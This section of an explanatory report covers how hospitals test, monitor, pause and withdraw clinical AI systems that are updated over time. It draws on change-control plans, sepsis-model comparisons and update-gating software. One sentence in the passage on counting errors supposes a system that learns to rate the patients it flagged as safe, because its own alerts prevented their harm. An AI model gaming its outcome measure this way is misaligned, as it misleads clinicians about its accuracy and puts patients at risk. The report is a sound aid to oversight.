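*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes letting the system change during the trial, an approach called dynamic deployment. The approach treats the model, its users, the display and the update process as one system, and judges it by results such as readmissions or the time a doctor spends on each note. The hospital would use these results to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, switch to a new version or add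 limits on its output. The paper argues that freezing the model's weights doesn't freeze the system anyway, because users change how they work with it.

A trial in which the system keeps changing can show whether access to it helps patients, provided a control group works without it over the same period. A hospital considering a subscription needs to know this. But the result is an average over all the versions, so it may not reveal a month of harm if the system was beneficial over the rest of the year.

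Rosenthal and colleagues cite a precedent in early drug trials, where for more than 30 years researchers have used each patient's result to decide how to treat the next. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those researchers adjust the treatment by a rule they set beforehand, and the drug stays the same.

Updates also make errors harder to count. Suppose an agent handles 250 cases a month without an error, and its developer changes it every month. After a year it has handled 3,000 cases without an error, but each version has handled only 250, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%. The clinic can combine the months only if it has reason to think that the versions make the same errors. A system that learns from outcomes may also learn to rate the patients it flagged as safe, because its own alerts prevented harm to them.

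Rosenthal and colleagues expect dynamic deployment to bring less benefit for predictable tasks such as reading images, and they accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits for surgical robots and autonomous systems. It is a reasonable choice for software that drafts notes for a doctor to read and correct. A system that sorts or rejects referrals should stay fixed between releases, and the clinic should retest it after each change, more extensively for larger changes.

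| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Recalculate the results from predictions and diagnoses already on file |
| Edited instructions, or new documents for the system to search | A fixed set of old letters, plus recent letters that nobody used in making the change |
| New model version | The same two tests, a silent run beside the old version, and a test of whether staff catch planted errors |
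| New use, or authority to act alone | Start again from the statement of intended use |

Running two versions on the same letters saves work, because only the letters on which they disagree can show which is more accurate. If the versions disagree on 30 letters out of 1,000, experts only have to judge those 30. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes how four American health systems compared Epic's first sepsis model with its replacement. They kept the old model running silently after the new one took over the alerts. The old model had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. Only the new model's alerts could influence care, so the comparison was not quite even.

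### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

American regulators have found a workable compromise between freezing a device and letting it change freely. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), developers of AI medical devices can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorizes both, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not permit new intended uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

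*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used to build it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. These requirements let the developer improve the software but prevented it from setting the standard after seeing the results.

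European law has a similar but less detailed exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" unless the provider defined the change in advance. The act does not specify how precise that definition must be.

Such plans bind the maker of a device, so they may not help a hospital that connects a general-purpose model to its own records. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the FDA's earlier principles for these plans mostly concern monitoring predictive performance, which would not have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example. They want hospitals to monitor treatment and patients' outcomes as well, and they consider a trial that randomizes caregivers the best test.

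*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of a change plan into software that tests each proposed update on a fixed set of cases, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In a demonstration with a sepsis model, one update had a sensitivity of 70.2%, above the minimum of 66%. The software still sent it for review because the original had reached 72.3% and the permitted drop was 1.5 percentage points.

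Comparing each update with the original is a valuable safeguard. Ten updates in a row could each lose one point against the version before, pass every time, and together lose ten. In another test, badly corrupted data made the new version fail and also set off the alarm for the old one. A hospital in that position has no safe version to run and must be able to work without the model. (Afdideh and colleagues chose the thresholds for illustration and created most of the sepsis model's problems on purpose, so the test shows that the decision rules work as designed, not how well they would catch problems in a hospital.)

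### What to monitor and when to pause

A hospital can't rely on official incident reports to detect a gradual loss of accuracy in an AI device. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about 823 AI devices, which judged the American reporting system insufficient. Such a loss does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it.

The skin clinic receives about 20 letters a week and can set its own triggers. The figures below are illustrations.

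| What to track | How often | Pause when |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with no result in time | Daily | There are two in one week |
| Answers to 30 fixed test letters | Daily | They vary more than repeated runs of the same version did |
| Share of patients on the urgent list, normally 20% | Monthly | It falls below 7% or rises above 33% |
| Serious errors that staff catch or report | As they occur | There is one |
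| Cancers that the system put on the routine list | As diagnoses arrive | There are four in 12 months |
| Time from referral to treatment for patients with cancer | Quarterly | It is longer than before the system arrived, with no other explanation |

The first row catches failures unrelated to the model's judgement. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting eye disease that matched specialists on stored images but failed in Thailand because poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out. The second row can reveal that a provider has changed the model without telling the clinic.

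The fifth row measures what matters most, but it is slow to reveal a decline. At a clinic that sees 20 cancers a year, a system that still catches 95% of them would miss four or more by chance in fewer than 2% of years. If its sensitivity had dropped to 80%, it would miss that many in only 59% of years, so the clinic could easily use a much worse system for a year without noticing. Ten similar clinics that pool their results would see 200 cancers a year and could detect the same decline within months.

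Changes in the inputs show up sooner. Afdideh and colleagues' software distinguished one hospital's patients from another's in every batch of 500 or more, and raised no false alarms. But the skin clinic still needs six months to collect 500 letters. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that such indirect monitoring may miss changes that matter to patients, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to do it routinely. A change in the inputs is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

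### Returning to the earlier process

When a trigger goes off, the clinic should follow a written procedure:

1. Hide the system's advice and remove any permission to act, but keep it running silently so that testers can study the fault.
2. Send all new letters to the staff who sorted them before.
3. Find the last date on which the checks were clean, and have a dermatologist reread every letter the system has put on the routine list since then.
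4. List the agent's unfinished actions, such as unconfirmed bookings and unanswered messages, and give each one to a named person.
5. Restart only after the repaired system has passed the tests for a new version.

Going back to the previous version is faster, but the provider may have retired it, or it may have the same fault. The clinic's contract should provide for notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available.

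Withdrawing the system also requires that staff can still sort letters by hand. At a minute per letter, a small clinic can sort a year's letters in 17 hours. A hospital network with 100,000 letters a year needs about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time dermatologist, and may have given that time to other work. If staff keep sorting a sample of the letters before they see the system's advice, as in the first live study, they stay practised at sorting and every patient still benefits from the system. If returning to manual sorting is easy, a false alarm causes little disruption, so the clinic can use sensitive triggers for withdrawal.

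Many hospitals keep an old model even when a better one is available. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 organizations were still using the first and 95 were using the second, according to Epic's figures in the four-system study. The study does not explain why. Switching takes work, and the old model's AUC of 0.84 at one site suggests that some hospitals may have had good reason to keep it. But a hospital could know that only by testing the model on its own patients, and the poor results from Michigan had been public since 2021.

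The skin clinic can avoid this by giving its approval an end date, perhaps 12 months after the last full test. On that date the system goes back to silent running unless the lead dermatologist has reviewed recent results and signed a renewal. If everyone forgets, the clinic loses a useful tool for a few days instead of relying for years on one that nobody has checked.
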